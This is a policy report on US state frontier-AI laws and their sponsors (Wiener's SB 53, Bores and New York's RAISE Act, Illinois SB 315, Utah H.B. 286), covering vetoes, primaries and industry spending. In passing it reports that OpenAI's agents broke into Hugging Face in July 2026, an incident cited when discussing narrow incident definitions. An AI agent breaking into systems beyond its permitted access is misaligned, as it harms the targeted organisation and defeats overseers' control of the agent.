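
His district brought him both help and opposition. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so Wiener could easily consult people who understood the technology, but a bill that drove those companies away would have hurt his constituents. Pelosi's statement showed that the bill could also hurt his standing in his party. He pressed on in 2024 without any sign that voters were demanding it, which suggests that conviction played a large part, though by 2026 the subject was helping his career.

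### Newsom as gatekeeper

Newsom has signed many AI bills, but he has been less willing to let the state or a court decide that a company may not offer a product. In the month before the 2024 veto he signed more than a dozen AI bills, on known problems such as deepfakes, and in 2025 California enacted more than a dozen again, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, he vetoed a bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

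Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 do not explain why he accepted SB 53. Two of his three reasons for the veto also apply to the new law, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, leaves out small but dangerous models, and applies regardless of the sector in which a company deploys its model. The working group did meet his request for evidence. The other obvious change was that SB 53 dropped the liability, audit and shutdown rules, which sharply reduced the cost to the industry.

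Federal policy had also changed. In his veto message, Newsom pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing. By the time he signed SB 53 a year later, Trump had revoked Biden's AI order. Newsom's signing statement recommended the law as a model for policy beyond California, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*). Signing the bill let him oppose Trump and regulate AI while placing little burden on the companies in his state.

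Two bills from the 2025–26 session addressed outside checks, which SB 53 had left voluntary. State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, under which the state would license private bodies to certify AI developers. As introduced, it gave certified developers a defence in later lawsuits over harm. The defence would reward companies for accepting inspection, but could weaken victims' claims if the private bodies competed for customers by being lenient. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on independence, but would not require anyone to hire one.

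Neither bill reached Newsom in 2025. Their final outcome in 2026 is unconfirmed, so they do not indicate whether he had become more willing to accept independent checks than he was in 2024. His second and last term ends in January 2027, and the next governor will have the same veto power.

McNerney and Bauer-Kahan are the most likely to lead work on catastrophic AI risk in Sacramento after Wiener, though neither has his record on it. Bauer-Kahan has worked mainly on algorithmic discrimination and children's safety. McNerney, a mathematician, went the opposite way from Wiener, joining the state Senate in 2024 after sixteen years in the US House, where he co-chaired the AI caucus.

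### The race for Pelosi's seat

Wiener had said he would run for Congress only if Pelosi retired, but he announced his campaign in October 2025, a month before she said she was leaving, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. Pelosi had supported him for the state Senate in 2020. CBS News' *Wiener claims victory in race for Pelosi's congressional seat after Chan concedes* reports that in May 2026 she endorsed Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, and that many people saw this as a rebuke for his early start. Pelosi spoke about Chan's experience and the value of electing women. There is no sign that her disagreement with Wiener over SB 1047 played a part.

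Eleven candidates ran in the June primary, and the top two advanced regardless of party. A poll in early May had Wiener at 40%, Saikat Chakrabarti, a former congressional aide, at 18% and Chan at 17%. Chakrabarti had spent $8.8 million by mid-May, according to CBS News' *State Sen. Scott Wiener advances to general election*. ABC7 News' *Election Results* (2026) published totals in July that gave Wiener 41% and Chan 30%. If Pelosi's support explains Chan's rise, it seems to have drawn voters from Wiener's other rivals and few from Wiener.

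In August Wiener's campaign launched a parody AI chatbot that impersonated Chan. Pelosi and other Democratic women condemned it as a "gross misuse of technology" that attacked a woman of colour. Wiener apologised and took it down. It was a strange mistake for the best-known AI regulator in state politics, but he still won the election.

Chan conceded on November 4. With 57% of the ballots counted, Wiener led 55.5% to 44.5%, according to Israel National News' *Jewish Democrat Scott Wiener declares victory in race for Pelosi's seat*. Chan expected the margin to narrow significantly, so the certified result is probably closer.

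The result is weak evidence of what voters think about catastrophic risk, because Wiener described affordability as his top priority and both candidates were Democrats in a heavily Democratic city. Critics on the left attacked his backers more than his AI bills. *Chan and Wiener will face off in November* (2026), published by the progressive San Francisco news site 48 Hills, called him a corporate Democrat backed by the technology and real-estate industries. He also received more than $3 million in support from Public First Action, a group that favours regulation and gets much of its money from Anthropic.

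Wiener replied that he had earned the group's support by being the first American legislator to get AI regulation passed, according to a summary of his MIT Technology Review interview in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). That claim is too broad, because Colorado passed a law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, but he was the first to get a law on frontier models passed.

### What a new member of the House can do

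In the same interview Wiener said he wanted a strong federal AI regulator, compulsory testing and audits, whistleblower protections and a "kill switch". SB 1047 included audits and the ability to shut a model down, but SB 53 does not, so he plans to seek from Congress much of what Newsom vetoed. His model for the regulator was a proposal by Representative Ro Khanna, who had signed the congressional letter against SB 1047. He would also like a seat on a select committee on AI, if Democrats create one.

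Wiener thinks there is little time. The day before his victory, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a report that many readers took as evidence that Anthropic's AI was now contributing significantly to its own improvement. Wiener called for the process to slow down and said cooperation with China was essential, according to Entrevue's *A New Face in US Congress to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. He said he was only "cautiously optimistic" that Congress would act.

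Wiener takes his seat on January 3, 2027. After chairing a powerful committee in the 40-member state senate, he will be among the most junior of 435 House members, as California Political Review's *Freshman Wiener Struts into DC* (2026) points out in a hostile opinion piece. In Sacramento he took SB 53 from introduction to signature in less than nine months, and the bill needed only simple majorities and the governor's approval. A federal bill needs the backing of House leaders, the president and, usually, 60 senators. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) reports that Democrats will lead the new Congress and plan several AI bills, but that Trump can veto them.

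Being in the majority will help him somewhat, because Democratic chairs can hold hearings on his subjects, call company executives to testify and let him add a clause to a larger bill that Congress has to pass. If Democrats lose the House in 2028, he will lose most of that. He could still find Republican partners and ask questions in committee, but he would have almost no say over which bills come to a vote.

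In return, he gains a say over matters outside a state senator's power. Congress can bind developers in all fifty states, set the budget of the federal testing centre and give it legal authority. It can also override SB 53, and Wiener opposes any broad federal preemption of state AI laws. He may be most useful at first in opposing preemption, because his law stays in force if Congress does nothing.

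## Alex Bores, New York's RAISE Act and the primary he lost

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the state's law on frontier AI and then ran for a safe Democratic seat in the US House of Representatives, as Scott Wiener did in the same year. Bores lost the primary in June 2026 after a group with money from AI investors spent more than $8 million against him. Many people took the defeat as a warning to other legislators, although the evidence that the spending caused it is weak.

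### The bill that passed in June 2025

Bores had worked in the technology industry for nearly a decade, including at Palantir, a data company that works for the US immigration authorities. He says he left because of that work. He entered the Assembly after the 2022 election. He wrote in *Alex Bores*, an article for *The Nation*, that he was the first Democrat with a computer science degree to win office at any level in New York State.

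In March 2025, Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The original text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required annual independent audits, protected whistleblowers and set fines as a share of the developer's spending on computing. It also covered smaller models that a company had trained on the output of a frontier model, which partly addresses Newsom's objection that small models can be dangerous too.

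Both chambers passed an amended version of the RAISE Act on June 12. The votes were 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) summarizes the bill without mentioning audits or whistleblowers, so legislators had apparently dropped both provisions by then.

The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, kept the central rule of Wiener's SB 1047, a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. New York was the second large state to pass such a rule, less than nine months after Newsom vetoed California's.

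### How Governor Hochul rewrote it

Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, waited until December to act. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that the bill would have died by pocket veto if she had done nothing by the end of the year. Bores and Gounardes had more than the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override an ordinary veto. But a pocket veto does not send a bill back to the legislature, so their majorities gave them little protection, and Hochul could bargain over the whole text.

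Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with the exact wording of California's SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators then negotiated some stronger provisions back in. She signed the bill on December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it in the new year. The legislature passed the amendments by March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed them on March 27.

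The table compares the bill of June 2025 with the amended law, whose text comes from the New York State Senate.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Final law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train models above 10^26 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Changed |
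| Harm | At least 100 people dead or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion, in one incident | Slightly broader |
| Safety plan | Developer publishes a plan | Developer publishes a plan and must follow it | Kept |
| Safeguards | Must prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer sets its own standards | Lost |
| Release | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | Legal if the developer publishes a report on the model | Lost |
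| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summary of risk assessments and their results | Mostly lost |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Deadline kept |
| Supervision | Mainly the attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office that can write rules | Added |
| Fines | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Cut by 90% |
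| Start | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2027 | Delayed |

Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had a point, because nobody could have known how a court would interpret "unreasonable risk". But her version, like SB 53, is specific only about paperwork and lets each company set its own safety standards.

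A better argument for the change is that companies now face nearly the same rules in both states. The two laws require the same safety plans and model reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The industry lobby group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed this as a step away from a patchwork of state laws.

New York's law is still stronger than California's in a few places. It requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. However, Hochul's text adopted California's narrow definition of an incident, so New York's law, like California's, would probably not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

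The new office may be the more valuable addition. It can require more reporting than the law does, so officials could strengthen the disclosure rules without another vote in the legislature. To build or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a statement naming its main owners and pay its share of the office's costs. This is registration rather than licensing, because the law gives the office no power to turn down a developer that files and pays.

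### The primary in New York's 12th district

Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring after 34 years in Congress. Democrats outnumber Republicans by about seven to one in his district, which covers the middle of Manhattan, so the primary on June 23, 2026 would effectively choose his successor. With most votes counted, Micah Lasher had about 39% and Bores about 35%. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 10.8%, according to Our Town Downtown.

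Leading the Future, a super PAC, was the first AI group to enter the race. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The group's donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. It announced its campaign against Bores in November 2025, before Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

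The largest sums, mostly from Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, were as follows.

| Group | Main source of money | Purpose | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big, an arm of Leading the Future | AI investors and executives | Against Bores | Over $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, an arm of Public First | Partly Anthropic | For Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive and Anthropic investor | For Bores | $3.3 million |
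| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people with links to AI safety groups | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Stand For New York | Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor | For Lasher | At least $10 million |

Published totals for outside spending on the race range from $27 million to more than $40 million, mainly because they include different groups. Transformer's figure of over $27 million covers only the AI groups. Adding Bloomberg's money brings the total to about $37 million. Gioino (2026) says in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* that all outside money topped $40 million, which is plausible if smaller groups spent the rest.

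The spending totals also depend on when they were counted, because much of the spending for Bores came late. AP's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026) put Leading the Future's spending at $7.6 million shortly before the vote. The same article reported $6 million in support for Bores from one Public First subsidiary, while a post-election report from NDTV Profit put Public First's support at $15 million. Leading the Future claimed that five groups had spent $21 million for Bores, according to Janssen's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (2026). NewsGhana's *Big Tech Pours US$125 Million Into Race Against AI Watchdog Candidate* mistakenly attributes to this race the money that Leading the Future had raised for the whole country.

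### Whether industry money defeated him

The $8 million spent against Bores could have decided the race. He would have won if about one voter in forty had switched to him from Lasher, and that much money buys a lot of advertising in one district. The advertisements could be effective with little mention of AI because they attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a damaging subject in a very liberal district where many voters detest Trump's immigration policy.

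The timing also favoured Leading the Future. NewsGhana reported that in March 2026, four months after the group had declared its campaign, Public First Action was spending only $450,000 on Bores. His rivals also used his allies' later spending against him. Schlossberg told him that he was in the middle of a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", and other candidates called him a pawn of one company against another.

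But Bores was losing before the campaign against him began. When Leading the Future entered the race, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave him a 10% chance of winning and Lasher 61%. On the day before the vote, they gave Bores 31% and Lasher 68%. An independent poll in April put Bores nine points behind. Polls in May put the two within four points of each other, and some had Bores ahead. His position improved while the attacks ran, which is hard to explain if they were ruining him. The attacks may even have caused some of the improvement, since they made him nationally known and brought him donors he would not otherwise have had.

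Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for Nadler and been Hochul's director of policy, and both endorsed him. So did the city comptroller and the Manhattan borough president, according to Our Town Downtown. Bloomberg alone spent more supporting Lasher than Leading the Future spent opposing Bores.

The AI groups that backed Bores spent more than $19 million, over twice what Leading the Future spent. If Bloomberg's contribution counts as opposition spending, outside groups spent about $18 million against Bores, nearly as much as they spent for him. Lasher could well have won without any AI money in the race.

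The result is also hard to read as a vote against regulating AI, because Lasher had supported the RAISE Act. He promised to back a national moratorium on building data centres, resist government use of AI for mass surveillance, and create a national wage insurance scheme. On election night he said he would not take his cues from either of the big AI companies. Before the vote, Brad Carson, who runs Public First, had said that Lasher was very good on AI and that "we win either way".

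Carson's remark is true of votes in Congress but less true of who champions legislation. Bores ran on compulsory reporting, independent safety tests for frontier models and a possible kill switch, while Lasher's promises concern jobs, civil rights and data centres. Lasher may well vote for a bill on catastrophic risk, but nothing in his campaign suggests that he would write one.

The attacks probably lost Bores some votes, and the race was close enough that they could have decided it. Nobody can show that they did, because the same attacks also brought him money and attention. Most likely, he lost because he started far behind a well-connected local politician who had the retiring member's support.

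### What one race can show about deterrence

Leading the Future seems to have wanted to deter other legislators from regulating AI as well as defeat Bores. Bores wrote that its founders had said publicly they wanted to "make an example" of him, and he predicted that if they succeeded, legislators everywhere would avoid the subject. The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, had provided a model in 2024, when it spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. Leading the Future, however, says that it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead, and it eventually accepted the amended RAISE Act.

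Deterrence depends on what other politicians believe. A state senator who thinks AI money ended Bores's career may drop a bill even if the money had little effect on the race, and a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to compare many legislators before and after June 2026, including some with no reason to fear a well-funded opponent. Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed by the time of the primary, so there was no second case to compare. The group had also picked a target who was already likely to lose, which made it easier to look powerful.

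The race does show that an attack of this size can provoke a larger response. That is only slight comfort to other champions, because Bores's $19 million came from a few sources that cannot do the same for every state legislator who writes an AI bill. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, a Colorado legislator who had made state AI laws central to his campaign, both won their seats in November, and other politicians can now weigh those victories against Bores's defeat. Brown, the original example, won a Senate race that same month.

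### Donors and company staff after the race

Winning created problems for Leading the Future. OpenAI had already begun to distance itself from the group in June, when it said that Brockman, its president, and his wife had donated in a personal capacity and that the company neither directed the group nor had visibility into its operations, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting*. In July it emerged that seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed partly to counter the network Brockman was funding, as Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*.

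Brockman then backed out of giving another $25 million. NDTV Profit attributes this to massive pushback from OpenAI's employees after the Bores race. He withdrew in September, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which cites the *New York Times*. In mid-October Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the group's only named Democratic funder, said he would not donate again.

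Brockman's withdrawal alone cost Leading the Future about three times what it had spent against Bores. The primary may not fully explain the withdrawal, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and the company's staff had other grounds for wanting stricter rules by September. The group still had enough money to spend at least $54 million on the midterm elections. But a donor considering funding the next such campaign now has to take into account that his own employees might object, which was much harder to foresee in 2025.

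### What Bores has done since

On September 15, 2026, Bores launched a non-profit called Who Decides with Anna Myers, his former chief of staff. It had already raised $10 million and hopes to raise another $20 million in 2027. In 11 battleground states, Bores wants to bring together organisations that Democrats already trust and help them agree on a minimum programme for AI before the 2028 presidential election. He told Gioino that seven likely presidential candidates had contacted him since his defeat, and that 16 members of Congress had done so in the week after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned.

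All of them were Democrats. Bores says he will talk to anyone, and polls give him some reason to seek Republican support too. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Bores himself cites a figure of 80%. A programme built among Democrats could help decide what the next Democratic president proposes, but passing it would probably take Republican votes in the Senate. After the midterms, a spokesman for Leading the Future similarly advised any "failed candidate" serious about regulation to build a broad coalition.

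### Who will oversee the law in Albany

Bores's term in the Assembly ends on December 31, 2026, the day before the RAISE Act takes effect. The new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in New York, has the main responsibility for overseeing the law. Developers pay for the office, which answers to the department's superintendent, collects their reports and writes the rules. Who will head the office is unconfirmed.

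Only the attorney general can sue a company for the larger fines, of up to $1 million or $3 million. The office itself can fine companies only over registration, at $1,000 a day for a missing or false filing. It must consider sending incident reports to the attorney general but does not have to pass them on, so enforcement will depend on how well the two agencies work together.

Legislators will see much less than the office does. Incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. Beginning in January 2028, the office must send an annual report, with incidents anonymized and aggregated, to the governor, the leaders of both chambers, and the senior members of the Senate's Internet and Technology committee and the Assembly's Science and Technology committee. Those committee members will be best placed to ask whether the office is doing its job. Gounardes knows the law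 best of anyone likely to remain in the legislature, but it gives him no special role as its author. If the office is slow to write rules in 2027, somebody in Albany will have to notice without the help of a report. Bores would most likely have done that over the past two years.

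## Illinois and Utah: two later state bills and their sponsors

Scott Wiener and Alex Bores will both have left their state legislatures by early January 2027, so further state laws on frontier AI will mostly need new sponsors. Mary Edly-Allen, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the Utah House of Representatives, became sponsors of such bills in early 2026. Both bills drew heavily on California's SB 53. Edly-Allen's became law in July with only five votes against it, while Fiefia's never reached a final vote in the Utah House.

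### How Illinois passed SB 315

Edly-Allen filed two bills in the Illinois General Assembly on February 3, 2026. *SB3312* proposed a public computing cluster called ILCompute, clearly modeled on California's CalCompute. *SB3261* covered both catastrophic risk and the safety of children who use chatbots. A 2026 House bill, *HB4799*, kept the title of the California statute.

Bill Cunningham, another Democratic senator, proposed a rival bill that was more favorable to developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a company that published a safety protocol and a report on its model would have been liable for critical harm only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

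The law came from a different bill, SB 315, a predatory-loan bill left over from 2025 whose entire text Edly-Allen replaced, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). This saved time because SB 315 had already been through a committee and a second reading. She filed the new text on May 11. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21 and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The House speaker, Emanuel "Chris" Welch, briefly sponsored it in the House before handing it to Daniel Didech, and Cunningham signed on as a co-sponsor.

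OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, although OpenAI had opposed Wiener's SB 1047. In April 2026 OpenAI's representative still told Illinois senators that the federal government was well placed to lead, but she welcomed "aligned frameworks" from Illinois, California and New York, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The rest of the industry was less supportive. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes a fierce technology lobby that did not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

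Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed the bill on July 6. His approval was far easier to win than Newsom's or Hochul's had been. At the signing he said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation, and accused many of them of being captive to special interests. There is no sign that he pushed for the bill before it reached him, so Edly-Allen and Didech were its champions.

### What the annual audits add

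Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* largely matches California's law, with the same compute threshold, $500 million revenue test and definition of catastrophic risk. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, as in New York. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, and update those who do each month on the company's response.

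The main addition is a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor gets access to whatever the work reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on safety plans and disclosure, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

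Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). (The final RAISE Act requires none, although WTOP News says New York requires a single audit.) Under California's SB 53, officials who suspect that a company is ignoring its own safety plan must find the evidence themselves. Illinois will require an annual audit by an independent auditor with access to the company's records. A company that skips the audit risks a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million if it has violated the law before. Six companies promised President Trump in September that they would use outside auditors, but that promise carries no such penalty.

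TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection had some merit because the law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, and there are few for frontier AI. Didech replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Checking whether a company did what it promised is also less subjective than judging whether its model is safe.

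The audit's main weakness is that it checks only whether a company has followed its own plan. Scott Wisor is policy director of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53 and helped shape the Illinois bill. He pointed out that a company could follow its plan exactly, satisfy the auditor, and still release something risky. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again. The law entitles the attorney general only to a redacted copy of the report, although another clause is written as if the state will sometimes hold the full one.

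The law requires large developers to register with the state's emergency management agency from January 1, 2027. The audits and the requirement to publish a safety plan begin a year later.

### Fiefia's bill and the White House memo

Fiefia worked in technology sales, including at Google, before he joined the Utah House in January 2025. His H.B. 286, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow a "public safety plan" for catastrophic risk. Those running a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that children were likely to use would also have needed a child protection plan. Developers would have had 15 days to report incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

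H.B. 286 was stronger in one respect than any of the three state laws that passed. It would have counted a loss of control over a model as an incident even if nobody was hurt, as long as the loss of control showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under that definition, OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that the break-in at Hugging Face was exempt.

Michael McKell, a Republican, agreed to sponsor the bill in the Senate, and on January 27, 2026 a House committee recommended it by 8 votes to 0, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026). In his announcement in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* (2026), Fiefia claimed that 90% of Utah voters supported the bill. That figure probably depends on how the pollster described the bill, since few voters are likely to have read it.

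On February 5 the House "circled" H.B. 286, setting it aside on the floor so that members could return to it later. A week later the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls H.B. 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on March 3 and killed it on March 6 by striking its enacting clause, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026).

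The memo cannot explain why members set the bill aside, because it arrived a week later. House leaders could still have brought the bill back at any time before March, though, and the memo gave them a strong reason not to. White House officials also spoke to Fiefia several times over those weeks and told him that no change would make the bill acceptable, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*. Some of that pressure may have come before February 5. AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) says the administration "helped block" the bill, which is probably the strongest claim anyone can make.

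The memo gave no reasons. McKell said the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them when asked, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). Trump's December order against state AI laws had exempted child safety, which was half of Fiefia's bill.

Conservatives outside government disagreed about the bill. The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) called it a measured bill that created no new agency and left technical design to companies. In *Why the White House Wants Utah's AI Transparency Bill Dead*, Conservative Ladies of America feared that companies would have to verify users' ages, and that this would lead to digital identity systems. The bill did not require age checks, but a company might well have introduced them to reduce the risk to children.

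Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, said that week that "regulation should be left to the states", but the example he gave was narrower. He did not object to a company developing its model to compete with China, but he would step in once it sold sexualized chatbots to children in Utah. On that view, the state has a much weaker claim to regulate catastrophic risk, the subject of half of H.B. 286.

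Cox later moved closer to Fiefia's position. In September, the Salt Lake Tribune reported that he was calling for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, both of which had been in H.B. 286. Meanwhile, *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes how the state lets companies test new AI products under customized oversight while officials study what rules they need.

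### How copying helps a new sponsor

The legislator who wrote the first frontier AI law had to settle many technical questions, including whether the computation used to fine-tune an existing model counts toward the threshold, whether a model has helped to build a weapon if it only repeats what is in a library book, and who is responsible when a model does damage in combination with other software. A legislator who gets these wrong may exempt a dangerous model or cover a harmless one, and most legislators have no one on their staff who could spot the mistake.

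A later sponsor can take the answers to all three questions from an existing law. The answers in the Illinois law and the Utah bill are nearly the same, often in the same words. Under both, for instance, developers are to draw on "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A sponsor who copies can also say that the leading companies already follow these rules in California, which makes it hard to argue that the rules are unworkable.

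Sponsors of later bills still have to defend whatever is new in them. In Illinois, much of the industry's criticism was about audits, and the sponsors had help addressing it. Secure AI, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency asked for changes that clarified who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect company secrets. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, Wisor also testified that three leading companies had reported that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. Edly-Allen and Didech did not have to invent a way to regulate frontier models, but they still had to judge this advice and win the votes.

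Advocates probably supplied part of the Utah text too. In his announcement, Fiefia credited "extensive input from AI experts and child safety groups" but did not name them. Two weeks after his bill appeared, Edly-Allen filed SB 3261, which has the same unusual pairing of public safety and child protection. Either both sponsors worked from one template or she borrowed from him, but who wrote the shared parts is unconfirmed.

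Illinois legislators also copied a mistake in California's law, its narrow definition of an incident. The break-in at Hugging Face exposed this gap in the same month that Pritzker signed the bill.

### The case for a single federal standard

The White House relies on the argument in Trump's December order that a patchwork of state rules would hold American companies back in competition with China. OpenAI adds that the federal government has the resources, expertise and institutions for the job. TechNet's complaint about audits also supports a federal approach, since a national body could write one standard for every auditor.

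Illinois is a good example for critics of state-by-state AI regulation. A frontier model is much the same product in every state, so an audit required by Illinois in effect covers the whole country. Illinois legislators estimated that California, New York and Illinois have about 40% of the American AI market but only about 20% of the population. People in the other 47 states had no vote on the rules. If each new state copies the law and adds one duty of its own, companies will eventually face a long list of duties that no legislature considered as a whole.

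So far, though, the three laws are similar enough that Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them essentially a national framework. The Illinois law also lets a developer comply by following federal rules instead, if those rules are at least about as strict on audits and incident reports. Until Congress passes such rules, overriding the state laws would leave companies with no binding duties on catastrophic risk in the United States.

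Concern about a patchwork of state laws poorly explains the White House's opposition to Utah's bill. On catastrophic risk, H.B. 286 would have required little that California did not already require, and Fiefia could have amended the parts that differed, but officials told him that no amendment would help. They seem to have objected to any state regulating frontier developers, and perhaps especially to a Republican state, whose law would have made it harder to dismiss such rules as a Democratic project.

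### Republican supporters and Republican champions

Democrats control both chambers and the governorship in Illinois, so Trump had little influence over the legislators and governor whose support Edly-Allen needed. A White House memo had more influence in Utah, where Republicans control all three. Governor Cox was sympathetic, but he could not sign Fiefia's bill unless the legislature passed it. AP reports that AI bills in Louisiana and Missouri, where Republicans also control the legislature, stalled because of the administration's resistance.

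Many Republicans will vote for such a law when nobody in their party is stopping them. The five votes against SB 315 all came from Republican senators, but no Republican in the House opposed it, and both Republican leaders in the legislature became co-sponsors. Most of the party's co-sponsors added their names on the day of the House vote or later, once passage was almost certain. Senator Sue Rezin signed on earlier, the day before the Senate voted, and had joined Edly-Allen's child protection bill in February. Fiefia is the only Republican in either state who wrote and introduced his own frontier AI bill.

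Fiefia's defiance of the White House does not seem to have hurt him with voters. On June 23, the day Bores lost in Manhattan, Fiefia beat incumbent state senator Dan McCay in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He is now senator-elect. A week before the primary, he had joined 202 other state lawmakers in a letter against a proposed three-year federal freeze on state AI laws.

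Fiefia made AI central to his campaign, but Utah Republicans were also worried about water and immigration, and one primary cannot show which issue decided their votes. Leading the Future, which opposed Bores, had not opposed him. Still, his win is consistent with a March Quinnipiac poll in which about six in ten Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. The obstacle to his bill in Utah was pressure from Washington on legislative leaders, which a popular sponsor could not overcome.

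A Republican who tries again may find the child-safety half of such a bill much easier to pass. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would bar states from requiring their own audits and incident reports from frontier developers but let them keep rules that protect minors. Fiefia has not confirmed whether he will reintroduce either half when he joins the Utah Senate in 2027.

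## The bipartisan Senate bills of Hawley, Blumenthal, Romney and others

Since 2023, senators of both parties have made several proposals that would require more of AI companies than Doug Fiefia's Utah bill would have, including federal licences for frontier models, compulsory government testing and a power to block a release. By December 2026 the Senate had not voted on any of them, though it had voted 99–1 to let states keep regulating AI.

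### Schumer's closed forums and the roadmap of 2024

Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, was majority leader in 2023 and so decided which bills came to a vote. He and three other senators, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, held nine private "AI Insight Forums" that autumn so that senators could learn about the technology before legislating. The guests included heads of technology companies, union leaders and academics. One of the forums was about extreme risks.

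In May 2024, the four senators published a roadmap in which they recommended that the United States spend at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. They left it to the Senate's committees to write the bills. On catastrophic risk, they mostly just asked committees to decide when the law should require testing before release.

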